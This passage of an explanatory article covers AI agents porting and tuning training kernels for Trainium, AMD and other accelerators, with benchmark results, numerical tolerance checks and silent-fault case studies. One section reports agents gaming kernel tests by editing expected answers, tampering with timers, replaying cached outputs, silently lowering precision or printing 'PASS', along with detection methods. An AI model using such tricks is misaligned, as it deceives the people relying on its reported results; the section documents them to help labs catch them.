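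Each lesson comes from a pair of kernels, one slow and one fast, and describes the change in general terms, with a few lines of simplified code from before and after. If a new kernel is more than 4% faster than the one it came from, the pair can become a lesson. AccelOpt also learns from changes that make a kernel more than 15% slower, with the summariser treating the new version as the slow one and the old version as the fast one. The memory holds 16 lessons, and newer ones replace the oldest.

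In the main experiments, AccelOpt kept 6 kernels per round, made 12 plans for each, implemented each plan twice and ran for 16 rounds. That is up to 6 × 12 × 2 × 16 = 2,304 versions of one kernel, about three times as many as in Autocomp's Trainium tests.

One simple change AccelOpt found was to move a transpose outside a loop, so that the kernel transposed a block of data once instead of 16 times. Another kernel, which combined matrix multiplication with softmax, produced more intermediate data than would fit on the chip and had to store some of it in main memory. AccelOpt first avoided these transfers by having the kernel recalculate the data when it was needed. In a later round, it reorganised the loops so that the kernel needed neither the extra storage nor the recalculation.

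To test the system, the researchers built NKIBench, a set of 14 kernels from real language-model workloads, including some from training. The Neuron compiler generated most of the starting versions. Instead of reporting only speedups, NKIBench compares each kernel with the shortest time the hardware would allow:

$$T = \max\left(\frac{\text{minimum memory traffic}}{\text{memory bandwidth}},\ \frac{\text{matrix operations}}{\text{Tensor Engine peak}},\ \frac{\text{other operations}}{\text{Vector and Scalar peak}}\right)$$

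The formula takes the largest of the three times because the engines and the memory can all work at once. If the times are 2, 3 and 1 milliseconds, *T* is 3 milliseconds, and a kernel that takes 6 milliseconds reaches 50% of its peak throughput. This percentage differs from the utilisation of a training run, because a kernel that mostly moves data could reach 100% while the Tensor Engine does almost nothing.

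On Trainium 1, AccelOpt raised the average performance of the 14 kernels from 49% to 61% of peak, with a geometric-mean speedup of about 1.23×. On Trainium 2, it raised the average from 45% to 59%. AccelOpt used only open-weight models. Claude Sonnet 4 reached almost the same speedup through repeated attempts at each kernel, but cost 26 times as much. AccelOpt cost $223 for all 14 kernels, or about $16 per kernel. These costs cover the language models but not the Trainium machines that tested the kernel versions.

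The memory helped less than the design might suggest. It let the search reach a similar speedup in 13 rounds instead of 16, which cut the cost by 16–17%, but beam search without it produced final results that were about as fast if it sampled enough kernels. The choice of executor mattered more than the choice of planner. Three different planner models gave almost identical results, while a weaker executor reduced the speedup from 1.24× to 1.20×. This suggests that implementing a good optimization correctly on Trainium is harder than thinking of one.

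The researchers compared AccelOpt with human-written code on two kernels. AWS's tutorial for Mamba contains three versions, which reach 28.4%, 30.1% and 52.7% of peak. AccelOpt started from the slowest and reached 54.6%, using a different loop order from the fastest human version. It also improved AWS's sample kernel for rotary position encoding, which tells a model each token's position in the text, from 21.1% to 29.6%. Tutorial and sample code may not be the best that AWS's engineers could do.

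Some kernels barely improved. One stopped at 82% of peak, which left little room for improvement. Another had to sum over a dimension of only 64, which fills half of the Tensor Engine's 128 partitions, and in some rounds AccelOpt produced no correct version of it. Attention heads of width 64 cause the same mismatch when the chip multiplies queries by keys. Searching for better kernels helps little if the model's dimensions don't suit the chip, at least with the instructions NKI offered at the time.

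AccelOpt's developers stress that, unlike Autocomp, it needs no list of optimisations from experts. It still needs some expert help. *Contour* (2026), which proposes another way to generate accelerator kernels, notes that AccelOpt's prompts for Trainium contain hardware constraints and NKI programming guidance. A lab moving AccelOpt to a different chip would have to write new prompts and a new profiling service. It would also need a separate tool for code that communicates between chips, because AccelOpt works on kernels that run on a single core.

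### Writing Trainium kernels from scratch

AccelOpt starts from a working kernel. If a port has none, an agent has to write one, and *NKI-Agent* (Tang, Huan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can do this. The agent has one tool that compiles a kernel and returns any errors, and another that runs the kernel on a first-generation Trainium chip and compares its outputs with PyTorch's. It can use up to ten turns per task.

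Tang and colleagues, who work at AWS, also tried to teach a smaller model NKI. They collected about 400 example operations, varied their shapes, number formats and combinations, and filtered the results down to 6,000 tasks. From these they selected 647 worked examples and used them to fine-tune Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model. The table shows the share of 150 test tasks for which each model wrote a correct kernel:

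| Model | One attempt, no tools | With tools, up to ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 14.0% | 20.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 19.3% | 20.7% |
| After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 15.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.0% | 77.3% |

The tools made an enormous difference to Opus 4.8, a frontier model. The paper describes a typical sequence in which the agent first calls a matrix-multiplication function that NKI doesn't have. A model with a single attempt would have failed here, but the compiler's error message includes the right function. The agent next gets the tile shape wrong and fixes it. The kernel then compiles but gives wrong answers because it doesn't add up the partial results, and the agent fixes this with a final change.

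Opus 4.8 also had better instructions. An earlier prompt assumed that all data was two-dimensional, but many tasks used three or four dimensions. Tang and colleagues added templates for these cases and a reminder to write every element of the output. They attribute most of the improvement on hard tasks to these additions. With tools and the new prompt, Opus 4.8 solved 74% of the hardest tasks, which included Transformer layers and Mamba blocks.

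Fine-tuning looks promising on a smaller test but much less so on a larger one. On 60 tasks, the fine-tuned model with tools solved 25.0%, compared with 16.7% for the original model and 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On 150 tasks, it solved one more task than the original, and Tang and colleagues didn't test Sonnet 4 on that set. They ran each experiment only once. Fine-tuning helped most clearly on simple operations without tools, raising the success rate from 34% to 50%.

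The smaller models did worse on simple operations with tools than without them. They sometimes broke correct code by reacting to harmless compiler warnings, so an agent should save any version that passes the tests before trying to improve it.

In an early version of the training data, 64% of the examples used wrong function names, and the model trained on it scored below the original model. Reinforcement learning failed because the reward depended only on whether a kernel was correct. Most kernels weren't, and the model got no credit for those that almost worked. The AMD experiments described earlier, which also rewarded speed or partial progress, had more success.

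The fine-tuned model costs about a hundredth as much per token as Opus 4.8, but for a port, that saving is unlikely to justify a success rate of around 20%. A training program may need only a few dozen custom kernels, and each failure leaves work for an engineer.

NKI-Agent measured correctness, not speed, so a lab would still have to tune the kernels it produces. AWS's Neuron agents, which turn model code into Trainium programs, can also produce a first version. The lab could then tune that version with a search like AccelOpt's.

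### Instruction sets that models have never seen

Pallas and NKI are rare in training data, but some public code exists for both. A chip from a new manufacturer may have none. *KernelCraft* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three such accelerators: PLENA (a research design, run in a simulator), AMD's NPU (a separate design from its GPUs) and Google's Coral NPU. These chips run models rather than train them, but writing kernels for them tests the same skill.

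The agents had to write assembly code, which is harder than using a language like Pallas or NKI because the program must specify individual instructions. Each agent received descriptions of the instructions and memory layout, and could search the documentation, check its syntax, run the kernel and compare the outputs with the right ones. Depending on the difficulty of the task, it had 15 to 25 rounds. GPT-5.2 did best of the four models tested:

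| Tasks solved by GPT-5.2 | PLENA | AMD NPU | Coral NPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 37 of 50 | 16 of 60 | 34 of 60 |
| Combined operations, such as attention | 19 of 40 | 3 of 35 | 1 of 10 |
| Whole model blocks | 0 of 10 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 5 |
| All tasks | 56% | 17% | 47% |

Across all four models, only one of 120 attempts at a whole block succeeded, a convolution block that Gemini 3 Flash wrote for the Coral NPU. Stronger models have since come out, so the exact success rates are dated. But the drop in success rate from single operations to whole blocks still supports porting a model piece by piece.

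Documentation quality again made a difference. PLENA's prompt was almost three times as long as the other two, mainly because it described the instructions in more detail. Practical programming advice helped more than formal specifications, and the description of the memory layout was the most useful supporting document. When Nie and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a worked example of an attention kernel for PLENA, the model solved four of five versions of a related attention task, up from one. A chip maker that wants agents to port code to its hardware could start by publishing this kind of documentation and worked examples.

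Some of the correct kernels were faster than the compiler's. For the convolution block on the Coral NPU, the compiler's code converted between integers and floating-point numbers inside the innermost loop. The agent precomputed the normalisation constants and used only integer arithmetic, which made the block up to about eight times as fast. New compilers often lack such optimisations, so an agent has more room to improve on them than on a mature compiler like XLA.

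An immature compiler is also a weak baseline. Nie and colleagues obtained handwritten kernels for one kind of convolution from the Coral NPU team and compared them with the agent's kernels on three input sizes. The agent's kernels took 8, 30 and 63 times as long as the handwritten ones. On the two larger inputs, they were also slower than the compiler's code.

Each new generation of a chip adds instructions that older training data doesn't contain. *KernelShift* (2026) provides tests in which agents optimise kernels for the same basic architecture as it gains new instructions. An agent that worked well on one generation of TPU or Trainium therefore needs updated documentation and fresh tests before a lab relies on it for the next.

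## Checking that the port computes the same thing

A ported kernel's outputs almost never match the original's digit for digit, even when the port is correct, so the lab has to distinguish ordinary rounding differences from bugs. Five checks help. It makes sense to run them in the order below, starting with single kernels, because a test of one kernel takes seconds and a failure points to a small piece of code.

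| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each kernel's outputs against a high-precision reference | Wrong indexing, skipped data, wrong sums across threads | The backward pass, and any shapes or values that nobody tested |
| Each kernel's gradients against the same reference | A backward pass that doesn't match the forward pass | Faults that need several kernels or chips to appear |
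| A short training run, with its loss curve laid over the original's | Errors in the optimiser, the data exchange or the way kernels fit together | Effects smaller than the normal variation between runs |
| The same run with several random seeds | A small but consistent difference in loss | Damage that hardly affects the loss |
| Test scores of the trained model | Lost abilities that the loss doesn't reveal | The cause of the damage |

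### Why two correct versions differ

Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round whatever doesn't fit, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Bfloat16 (BF16), a format used in much of training, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and the same happens when a second 1 is added. If the program adds the two ones first, it gets 258.

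Chips avoid the worst of this by adding up BF16 products in a more precise format, but they don't all do it the same way. In *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) worked out the undocumented rules by feeding the chips carefully chosen numbers. In BF16, NVIDIA's H100 and B200 add 16 products at a time and cut off the surplus digits of the result. AMD's MI300X adds eight at a time and rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. No software setting can make the AMD and NVIDIA chips agree exactly.

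Cutting off digits always moves a result towards zero, so the errors tend to build up instead of cancelling. Khattak and colleagues simulated a method that represents each high-precision number with several 16-bit ones. The B200's error was consistently larger than the AMD chips' error and grew with the length of the sums. A port to AMD may therefore be more accurate than the NVIDIA original, which is a good reason to compare both with a high-precision calculation instead of treating the original as correct.

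The 8-bit formats differ more. In one of them, the MI300X can represent numbers only up to 240, while the standard version goes up to 448. When lining up 8-bit products to add them, the H100 keeps 13 binary digits after the point, the MI300X keeps 24 and the B200 keeps 25. Moving between two generations of NVIDIA chips can therefore change the results too. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the arithmetic of ten GPU architectures and warns that such differences can affect the stability and reproducibility of training.

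*MoE Numeric Parity* (2026) describes how small differences can also compound through the 61 layers of a large mixture-of-experts model. One source of these differences is communication between chips. When GPUs pass partial sums around a ring, each chunk of the data is added up in a different order. The resulting tiny change can flip the choice of experts for a token, so that the two versions process it with different parameters. A few tokens with very different outputs are therefore not proof of a bug. The test should first compare the scores used to choose experts and count how many choices flipped.

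### Choosing a tolerance

A tolerance is the largest difference that a test accepts. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 2⁻⁷ apart, or about 0.0078. Rounding to the nearest one is off by at most half of that:

$$2^{-8} \approx 0.0039 \approx 0.4\%$$

The same relative limit holds for larger and smaller numbers, down to the smallest that BF16 can represent. So a correct kernel with BF16 outputs can differ from the reference by up to about 0.4%, even if everything before the final rounding was exact, and a test that allows only 0.1% would reject correct kernels.

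Rounding inside the kernel can add much more error. Near 10, BF16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding an attention score can change it by 0.03. Softmax then exponentiates the score, which changes the result by 3%. No single tolerance suits every operation. A practical method is to measure the error of a trusted BF16 version of the same operation against the high-precision reference, and allow the new kernel perhaps twice that.

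A looser limit can hide real bugs. Suppose a kernel should add up 1,000 positive numbers of similar size but skips the last five. Its sums are 0.5% too low, which passes a 1% test. There are two simple ways to expose this:

- Look at the direction of the errors. Rounding to the nearest number makes some results too high and others too low, but this bug makes nearly all of them too low.
- Run the kernel with 32-bit numbers. The rounding error becomes tens of thousands of times smaller, while the bug still takes 0.5% off every sum.

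The second test works only if the chip actually calculates in 32 bits. According to PyTorch's documentation, convolutions on NVIDIA GPUs default to TF32, a format that keeps only 11 significant binary digits. The reference can avoid this problem by using 64-bit arithmetic on a CPU.

Another mistake is to use a fixed tolerance for outputs of every size. PyTorch's comparison function accepts an output *ŷ* in place of the correct value *y* if

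$$|\hat{y} - y| \le a + r\,|y|$$

KernelBench, the benchmark behind many of the results above, sets both *a* and *r* to 0.01 for 16-bit formats. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found that an output of all zeros passes this test on 4 of their 60 problems. One of those 4 is a softmax over rows of 393,216 numbers. Each row of the output must add up to 1, so a typical correct value is about 0.0000025. Replacing it with zero causes an error about 4,000 times smaller than the tolerance.

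Two incorrect softmax kernels got through the checks. The first split each row into chunks of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each chunk separately, so every row added up to 384 instead of 1. For two days, Agarwal and colleagues thought it was their best result. The second wrote only 0.3% of its output and appeared to be 283 times as fast as the baseline. They investigated it only because memory bandwidth rules out such a speedup.

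Their replacement test compares the error with the size of the whole output:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum (\hat{y} - y)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum y^2}} < 0.02$$

An output of zeros gives a ratio of 100%, so it fails however small the correct values are. The largest single error must also be less than 5% of the largest correct value. One further check measures how much of the output the kernel filled in, and another tests whether the output follows known rules, such as softmax rows adding up to 1.

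The 2% limit is still rather loose for a port. Final rounding to BF16 usually contributes less than 0.2% to this ratio, so the kernel that skips five numbers in a thousand would pass. The limit catches fake kernels well, but a lab that plans to train with a kernel should set its own limit for each operation.

### Testing kernels and gradients

A kernel test needs many random seeds and all the shapes the lab expects to use, plus some awkward ones. Younesian and colleagues found that agents' kernels for AMD GPUs often failed on unseen shapes. The test also needs different kinds of input, because small random numbers rarely cause an overflow and don't test what happens when a mask removes every token in a row. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a stricter version of KernelBench, uses hidden tests with four input distributions.

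The test itself can be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues found ten measurement errors in their own 19 experiments. In one case, they forgot to reset the random seed before creating the second copy of a layer, so the two copies had different weights. Three correct convolution kernels then seemed wrong by 140%. That is close to the relative difference expected between two unrelated sets of random numbers of the same size, which is √2, or 141%. In another case, they divided errors by values close to zero, which made correct kernels look wrong by a factor of 10¹¹.

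Running a known-correct handwritten kernel through the whole test exposed four of the ten errors. A lab can also break a kernel on purpose, for instance by skipping the last tile, and check that the test rejects it.

Gradients need their own tests because agents usually write the backward pass as a separate kernel. A wrong gradient is easy to overlook if it points in roughly the right direction, because the loss still falls, only more slowly. The test should compare the gradient of each input separately, which for attention means the queries, keys and values.

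The reference gradients may also contain mistakes if someone wrote them by hand. The standard check is to change one input slightly in each direction and see how much the result changes:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \approx \frac{f(x + h) - f(x - h)}{2h}$$

This requires 64-bit numbers. In BF16, numbers near 3 are about 0.016 apart, so rounding would usually erase a change of 0.001 in the result. The lab should therefore verify the 64-bit reference this way and then compare the kernel's gradients with the reference.

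Gradients are often much smaller than outputs, which makes a fixed tolerance especially risky. A gradient of 0.00001 could be missing and still pass a test with a tolerance of 0.01. Chips also differ in how they handle small values. PyTorch's documentation warns that the matrix instructions on AMD's older MI200 GPUs replace extremely small 16-bit numbers with zero. In FP16, this affects everything below about 0.00006, which includes many gradients but few outputs that matter. BF16, the other common 16-bit format, covers a much wider range, so the problem hardly arises.

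### Comparing training runs

For the short run, both versions should load the same saved weights and read the same data in the same order. The lab should turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the model, because the same seed can produce different random numbers on different chips.

The first steps help locate a fault. The loss at step one depends only on the forward pass, so if it matches on both chips but the loss at step two doesn't, the fault is probably in the gradients or the optimiser. Later the loss curves will drift apart even in a correct port, because each update starts from slightly different weights. Drift can occur on a single chip too. megacpp's blog post *Determinism and bit-exact runs* accepts that two runs with the same seed on the same GPU agree in loss only to five or six decimal places.

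Whether a gap is too large depends on how much the loss normally varies, and one pair of runs can't show that. In an invented example, a lab trains a small model with five seeds on each chip. The final loss averages 2.500 on NVIDIA and 2.503 on the new chip, and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.004 on both. The standard error of the difference is

$$0.004 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{5} + \frac{1}{5}} \approx 0.0025$$

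The gap of 0.003 is 1.2 times the standard error, so chance could easily explain it. A gap of 0.012 would be almost five times the standard error and would need investigating. But five seeds can't rule out a real difference of 0.003. The lab would need about 15 runs on each chip for that gap to be twice the standard error. The lab should choose the number of seeds based on the size of the effects it hopes to measure in its research.

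The last check is to test what the trained model can do. Loss is an average over all tokens, so a fault that spoils long calculations or rare words may barely affect it. If the model trained on the new chip scores lower than the one trained on NVIDIA chips, the lab can run both models on both kinds of chip. If the model trained on the new chip does badly on both, the training went wrong. If both models do badly only on the new chip, the fault is in the software that generates or scores the answers.

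### How agents pass tests without doing the work

An agent that tries hundreds of changes and keeps whatever scores best will sometimes find a weakness in the test. It might edit the expected answers, change the function that measures time, or write a kernel that stores the right outputs during the correctness check and returns them again during timing.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a GPU kernel benchmark, rejected 589 of its agents' submissions, or 14.5%, for tricks of this kind. The most common, at 6.4% of all submissions, was to calculate in lower precision than the task required and convert the result back. Another 3.3% tampered with the timing functions, and 2.5% moved work to a queue that the timer didn't cover. Lower precision is the most worrying of these for a training port. The speedup is real, and the outputs may pass a loose test, but the extra rounding affects every training step.

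*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six tricks that appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded a model for good kernels. In one, the model called PyTorch's ready-made operation instead of writing a kernel. In another, it called the operation and then added its own kernel that only copied the result. To catch such cases, the developers used a program that analyses which code can run, and a second language model that reviews the kernel.

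Calling a ready-made library is cheating in a benchmark of kernel writing, but it may be fine for a lab that wants a working port. If AMD's own matrix multiplication is correct and faster than anything the agent can write, the port should use it. The lab only needs to know that the port calls the library, so that it doesn't credit the agent with a new kernel or look for a bug in the wrong place.

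Shan and colleagues describe several protections that AMD has added to its tools. AMD fixed a bug in GEAK that sometimes made it measure the original kernel instead of the agent's new version, without reporting an error. GEAK also has a mode that removes any changes the agent made to the test files. Apex, a tool that turns records of agents' work into training data, looks for code that simply prints "PASS". It also bans certain libraries, so an agent asked to improve a Triton kernel can't replace it with a call to one of AMD's tuned libraries.

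AMD says that since version 3, GEAK has also finalized the tests and measurements before the search begins and given each agent its own copy of the code. When GEAK has to write the tests itself, a misunderstanding of what the kernel should do could end up in both the test and the kernel, so the incorrect kernel would pass. An engineer should read such a test before the search starts.

Some kernels that cheat pass even strict tests. *KernelBench-Verified* had two language models review the code of 453 kernels that had passed the hidden tests and beaten a stronger baseline. The review led to six confirmed cases of cheating, or 1.3%. At that rate, a port with 30 new kernels would have about a one in three chance of including at least one that cheats. Reviewing 30 kernels by hand or with a second model is a small job compared with a wasted training run.

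### Faults that produced no error message

The best-documented silent faults come from model serving, where many people look at the outputs. Shan and colleagues found several in AMD's software by running DeepSeek-R1, a large mixture-of-experts model, on the school maths problems in GSM8K.

The worst bug was in a kernel for the model's expert layers that used a 4-bit number format. The kernel summed partial results in memory it hadn't cleared, so leftover values could get into the sums. The model wrote fluent text with wrong answers and scored 0. AMD fixed the kernel in June 2026. A short test can miss this kind of bug because unused memory often contains zeros. Filling the memory with invalid values before each test makes the error obvious.

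A second fault was still there in July. The model scored about 94% on GSM8K at every number of simultaneous requests except 64, where it scored about 80%, so a lab that tested only 32 and 128 requests would have missed the fault. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so chance would usually move a score of 94% by less than one percentage point. AMD attributed the drop to rare numerical cases that occurred only at this batch size, in the kernels that convert numbers to low precision, and declined to prioritize a fix.

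In another case, each part seemed to work until AMD's software combined them. Until March 2026, a setup that handled the prompt and the answer on separate machines scored over 95%, but its score fell to nearly zero when it also used a different way of dividing attention among the GPUs. AMD has since fixed this fault, but tests of single kernels are unlikely to find similar ones.

Anthropic had similar trouble in August and September 2025. It serves its Claude models on Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and TPUs, and says it has strict standards for making them equivalent. But InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults. One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The other two occurred on TPUs. A wrong server setting corrupted the output of three models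 for a few days to just over a week, and a bug in the XLA compiler affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The compiler bug was in an approximate method for finding the most likely next tokens. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic's own account, explains that the method sometimes returned completely wrong results and that a mismatch between BF16 and 32-bit arithmetic was involved. Anthropic switched to an exact method with higher precision. Its evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting, and the reports didn't point to a single cause because each fault had different symptoms on different chips.

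Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations. Mike Hearn, a software engineer quoted by InfoQ, was more struck that unit tests (small automatic tests of single functions) seemed to be missing. Evaluations and unit tests complement each other. An automatic test comparing the approximate method with an exact one could have found the compiler bug directly, but it would not have caught the server setting.

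The XLA bug also shows why reading the source code isn't enough, since a compiler can turn a correct kernel into a wrong program. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes using AI agents to search compilers for such bugs. A lab should test kernels with the same compiler version and settings that it uses for training, and repeat the tests after every update.

### What a silent fault costs research

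Porting errors are harder to notice in an experiment than in a model with users, who can complain about strange answers. The experiment only produces a number, which the researcher tries to explain by the idea being tested. Suppose a lab tries a new kind of attention on AMD GPUs and compares it with an older baseline from its NVIDIA machines. If the new run ends with a slightly lower loss, the cause could be the idea, the chip or the kernel. Rerunning the baseline on the AMD GPUs removes any effect that both versions share.

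That doesn't help when a fault affects only one side of the comparison. A new idea often needs a new kernel or new tensor shapes, while the baseline uses code that many people have tested. A researcher who compared batch sizes with the AMD software above could wrongly conclude that a batch size of 64 is bad for the model. When a bug makes a good idea look bad, the mistake can be harder to correct, because few people go back to an idea that failed.

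The lab can limit the damage by recording the chip, the kernel version and the compiler with every result. If it finds a fault later, it knows which experiments to repeat. It should also repeat its most important experiments, including a few that failed, on the original chips before building on the results. These repeats, like the other checks, use some of the chip time that the port was meant to provide.

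## From working kernels to a whole training run

A lab that has tested its kernels still has to make them work together on many chips for days or weeks. Zhang and colleagues moved part of Meta's training from NVIDIA to AMD GPUs and found it harder than moving inference. Training keeps many GPUs in step, so they exchange data constantly, and it also needs backward kernels and an optimiser. Engineers can tune inference separately for each model, but researchers run too many trials before settling on a model to tune every one, so the software has to be fast without that tuning.

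### Splitting the model and exchanging data

Labs usually have to split a large model across chips because training it takes more memory than one chip has. In a common setup, training takes 18 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight in BF16, 4 for its gradient, and 12 for the optimiser, which keeps a 32-bit copy of the weight and two running averages. A model with 20 billion parameters then needs 360 gigabytes, more than the 288 gigabytes on an MI355X. Activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass, need more memory still.

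Large runs combine several ways of dividing the work:

| Method | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model and a share of the batch | Gradients, once per step |
| Sharded data parallelism | A slice of the weights, gradients or optimiser data | Gradients, and weights when a chip needs them |
| Tensor parallelism | A part of each large matrix | Partial results, in every layer |
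| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers | Activations and their gradients, between neighbouring stages |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Tokens, to the chips with their experts and back |

The best combination depends on the chip. The MI350X has 60% more memory than the B200, but it can send 538 gigabytes per second to the other GPUs in its machine, compared with 900 for the B200. A plan that cuts the model into small pieces to fit the B200 may therefore be a poor choice on the MI350X, where larger pieces would fit and need less communication.

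Suppose eight GPUs each hold 20 gigabytes of gradients and have to add them up. In the usual ring method, each GPU passes on seven eighths of that amount twice, first to build the sums and then to share them:

$$2 \times \frac{7}{8} \times 20 = 35 \text{ gigabytes}$$

At full link speed, the exchange takes 39 milliseconds on the B200 and 65 on the MI350X. The GPUs can overlap the exchange with the backward pass if enough other work remains. If the communication library reaches only half the link speed, the exchange takes 130 milliseconds on the MI350X, and the GPUs are more likely to be idle while it finishes.

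Bugs in a whole training run differ from kernel bugs. If one chip skips a collective operation that the others have started, the whole run can hang without an error message, and an agent needs several machines to reproduce the problem. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's shortage of test GPUs mainly affects work across machines. Even with 2,000 more GPUs in July 2026 and another 6,000 due later in the year, AMD would have less than a tenth of the stable capacity that NVIDIA's developers have.

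### Checkpoints and failures

Hardware breaks during long runs, so the program regularly saves a checkpoint containing the weights, the optimiser state and the position in the training data. After a failure, the run goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the lost work. Each chip normally saves only its own part of the model, so a lab moving a half-finished run from NVIDIA chips to another kind needs software to reassemble the parts and divide them again across the new chips.

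If saving a checkpoint takes *C* minutes, the run saves one every *T* minutes, and failures come *M* minutes apart on average, then the share of time lost is roughly

$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the repeated work, which averages half an interval per failure. The loss is smallest, at √(2*C*/*M*), when *T* = √(2*CM*).

For example, if saving takes 2 minutes and a failure occurs every 10 hours, the best interval between saves is about 49 minutes, and the run loses 8% of its time. If the new chips fail twice as often, the loss rises to almost 12% even at the new best interval. The formula excludes restart time, which adds to the loss. A port that matches NVIDIA in a ten-minute test can therefore still get less training done in a month.

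### Anthropic's port to the MI355X

The best-known AI port of a whole system comes from Anthropic. At an AMD conference in July 2026, its co-founder and chief compute officer, Tom Brown, described how Anthropic had tried out AMD's hardware. According to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026), one engineer connected a rack of MI355X GPUs to Claude, told it to get the machine running and left for the weekend. Anthropic ended up with a graph that showed its leading model's performance on the rack "just going up and up and up over the weekend". The company had declined AMD's offer of engineers to help.

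李's Chinese report on the talk, *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, adds that Brown's team had expected a big project, and describes the result as a complete adaptation to the chip and to ROCm. That description goes too far if it implies that training was included. Shan and colleagues specify that Claude brought up Anthropic's internal inference stack, the software that runs finished models.

In November 2026, Anthropic gave figures for a port like this in an investor presentation before its stock-market listing. The fullest account is 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), another Chinese report. Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, took about three days to get one internal model's prompt processing to a usable speed on the MI355X. Anthropic compared this with 6 to 12 months for the conventional approach. Claude ported or wrote nearly all of the kernels, with little human help.

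A note in the presentation limited the result to prompt processing for a single model. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* (Downing, 2026) describes it the same way. The three days may be the weekend Brown talked about, since the chip and the length of time match, but 快科技 doesn't connect the two.

Prompt processing is the stage of inference in which the model processes the user's text before it generates an answer. Like the forward pass of training, it handles many tokens at once in large matrix multiplications. But the forward pass is only about a third of a training step's arithmetic, and Claude didn't have to port the backward pass, the optimiser, the gradient exchange or failure recovery. The port was incomplete even for inference, because generating an answer one token at a time puts different demands on the chip.

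The speed-up is also hard to judge. "Usable" could mean many things, and 快科技 gives no figures for throughput or utilisation. The 6 to 12 months seems to describe conventional ports in general, not engineers attempting the same task. Anthropic already ran Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, so Claude presumably had working code to start from and correct outputs to compare with. Anthropic was also presenting its own product to potential investors.

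The result is still impressive, because a leading model's forward pass contains many kernels that have to work together, while the benchmarks in earlier sections mostly test one kernel at a time. But 格隆汇's *Anthropic仅用3天完成AI模型适配AMD GPU 英伟达CUDA护城河遇挑战* (2026) reports that the slide presented GPUs as increasingly interchangeable. One model's prompt processing is weak evidence for that claim, especially as it applies to training.

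### Other ports finished in hours or weeks

Several other ports have attracted attention for their speed:

| Port | Time and workers | Source of the result | Left out or not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt processing for one Anthropic model, to MI355X | About 3 days, Claude | Anthropic | Training, text generation, measured speed |
| A "CUDA backend", to ROCm | 30 minutes, Claude Code | One Reddit user | Which program it was, measured speed |
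| CUDA-like software for d-Matrix chips | 10 hours, AI agents | The founder of Infinity | Functions covered, tests, measured speed |
| Modular's inference software, to MI355 | 2 weeks, two engineers | Modular | Training |

The 30-minute port is the weakest evidence of the four. Zuhair reports in *The “Famous” Claude Code Has Managed to Port NVIDIA’s CUDA Backend* that the Reddit user moved an entire CUDA backend to ROCm and had trouble only with differences in data layout. The user didn't identify the code. If it was a simple program, HIPIFY could have converted most of it without a language model. Zuhair doubts that the method would work as well on large programs with many connected parts, or on kernels that depend on the details of a chip's caches.

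Jeremy Nixon, who founded the start-up Infinity and used to work at Google Brain, claims that Infinity's agents took 10 hours to rebuild a CUDA-like set of software for the chip start-up d-Matrix. His claim appears in 凤凰网's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), a Chinese report based on one in Business Insider. CUDA includes libraries, debugging tools and software for coordinating thousands of chips, so the significance of the claim depends on how much of this the agents rebuilt. Producing a compiler and a few dozen kernels in 10 hours would be consistent with the results on AMD and Trainium, but replacing all of CUDA would be a far larger claim, and Nixon offers no measurements to support it.

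Two founders of AI software companies were more cautious in 凤凰网. Chris Lattner of Modular thinks agents have made chip software easier to build but are badly overhyped, because writing code is much less work than tuning it for production. Xu Bing of INT21, who previously worked at NVIDIA, sees verification as the main bottleneck. Both sell chip software or work closely with those who do, but their view is consistent with what AMD's developers found when agents cheated on kernel tests.

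Modular's port shows how quickly people can work under good conditions. *Achieving State-of-the-Art Performance on AMD MI355* (Sharpe, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how two of the company's engineers ported its inference software to the MI355 in two weeks in September 2025, even though one of them was on holiday for part of that time. The software served a model on the first day, and the engineers spent most of the remaining time making it faster, particularly its matrix multiplication.

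Modular's existing kernel multiplied two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices at 1,202 teraFLOPS on the new chip, compared with 1,561 for AMD's library. Changing the kernel's settings raised its speed to 1,610 within a day. After two weeks, Modular measured up to 2.2 times the throughput of AMD's version of vLLM. Some of the delays were unrelated to kernels and came from misconfigured hardware and a missing component in the software that managed the machines.

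Modular could work this fast because it had spent several years separating the parts of its software that depend on the chip from those that don't. It estimates that 99.9% of the software doesn't. The same kernels also had to run on the older MI300 and MI325, so this was more a move between related chips than a port from NVIDIA. Still, two people did in two weeks a job that sounds similar to one for which Anthropic allowed 6 to 12 months. How long a port takes people depends heavily on how the software was structured beforehand, and so does any claim about the time an agent saves.

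### How Meta trains on AMD GPUs

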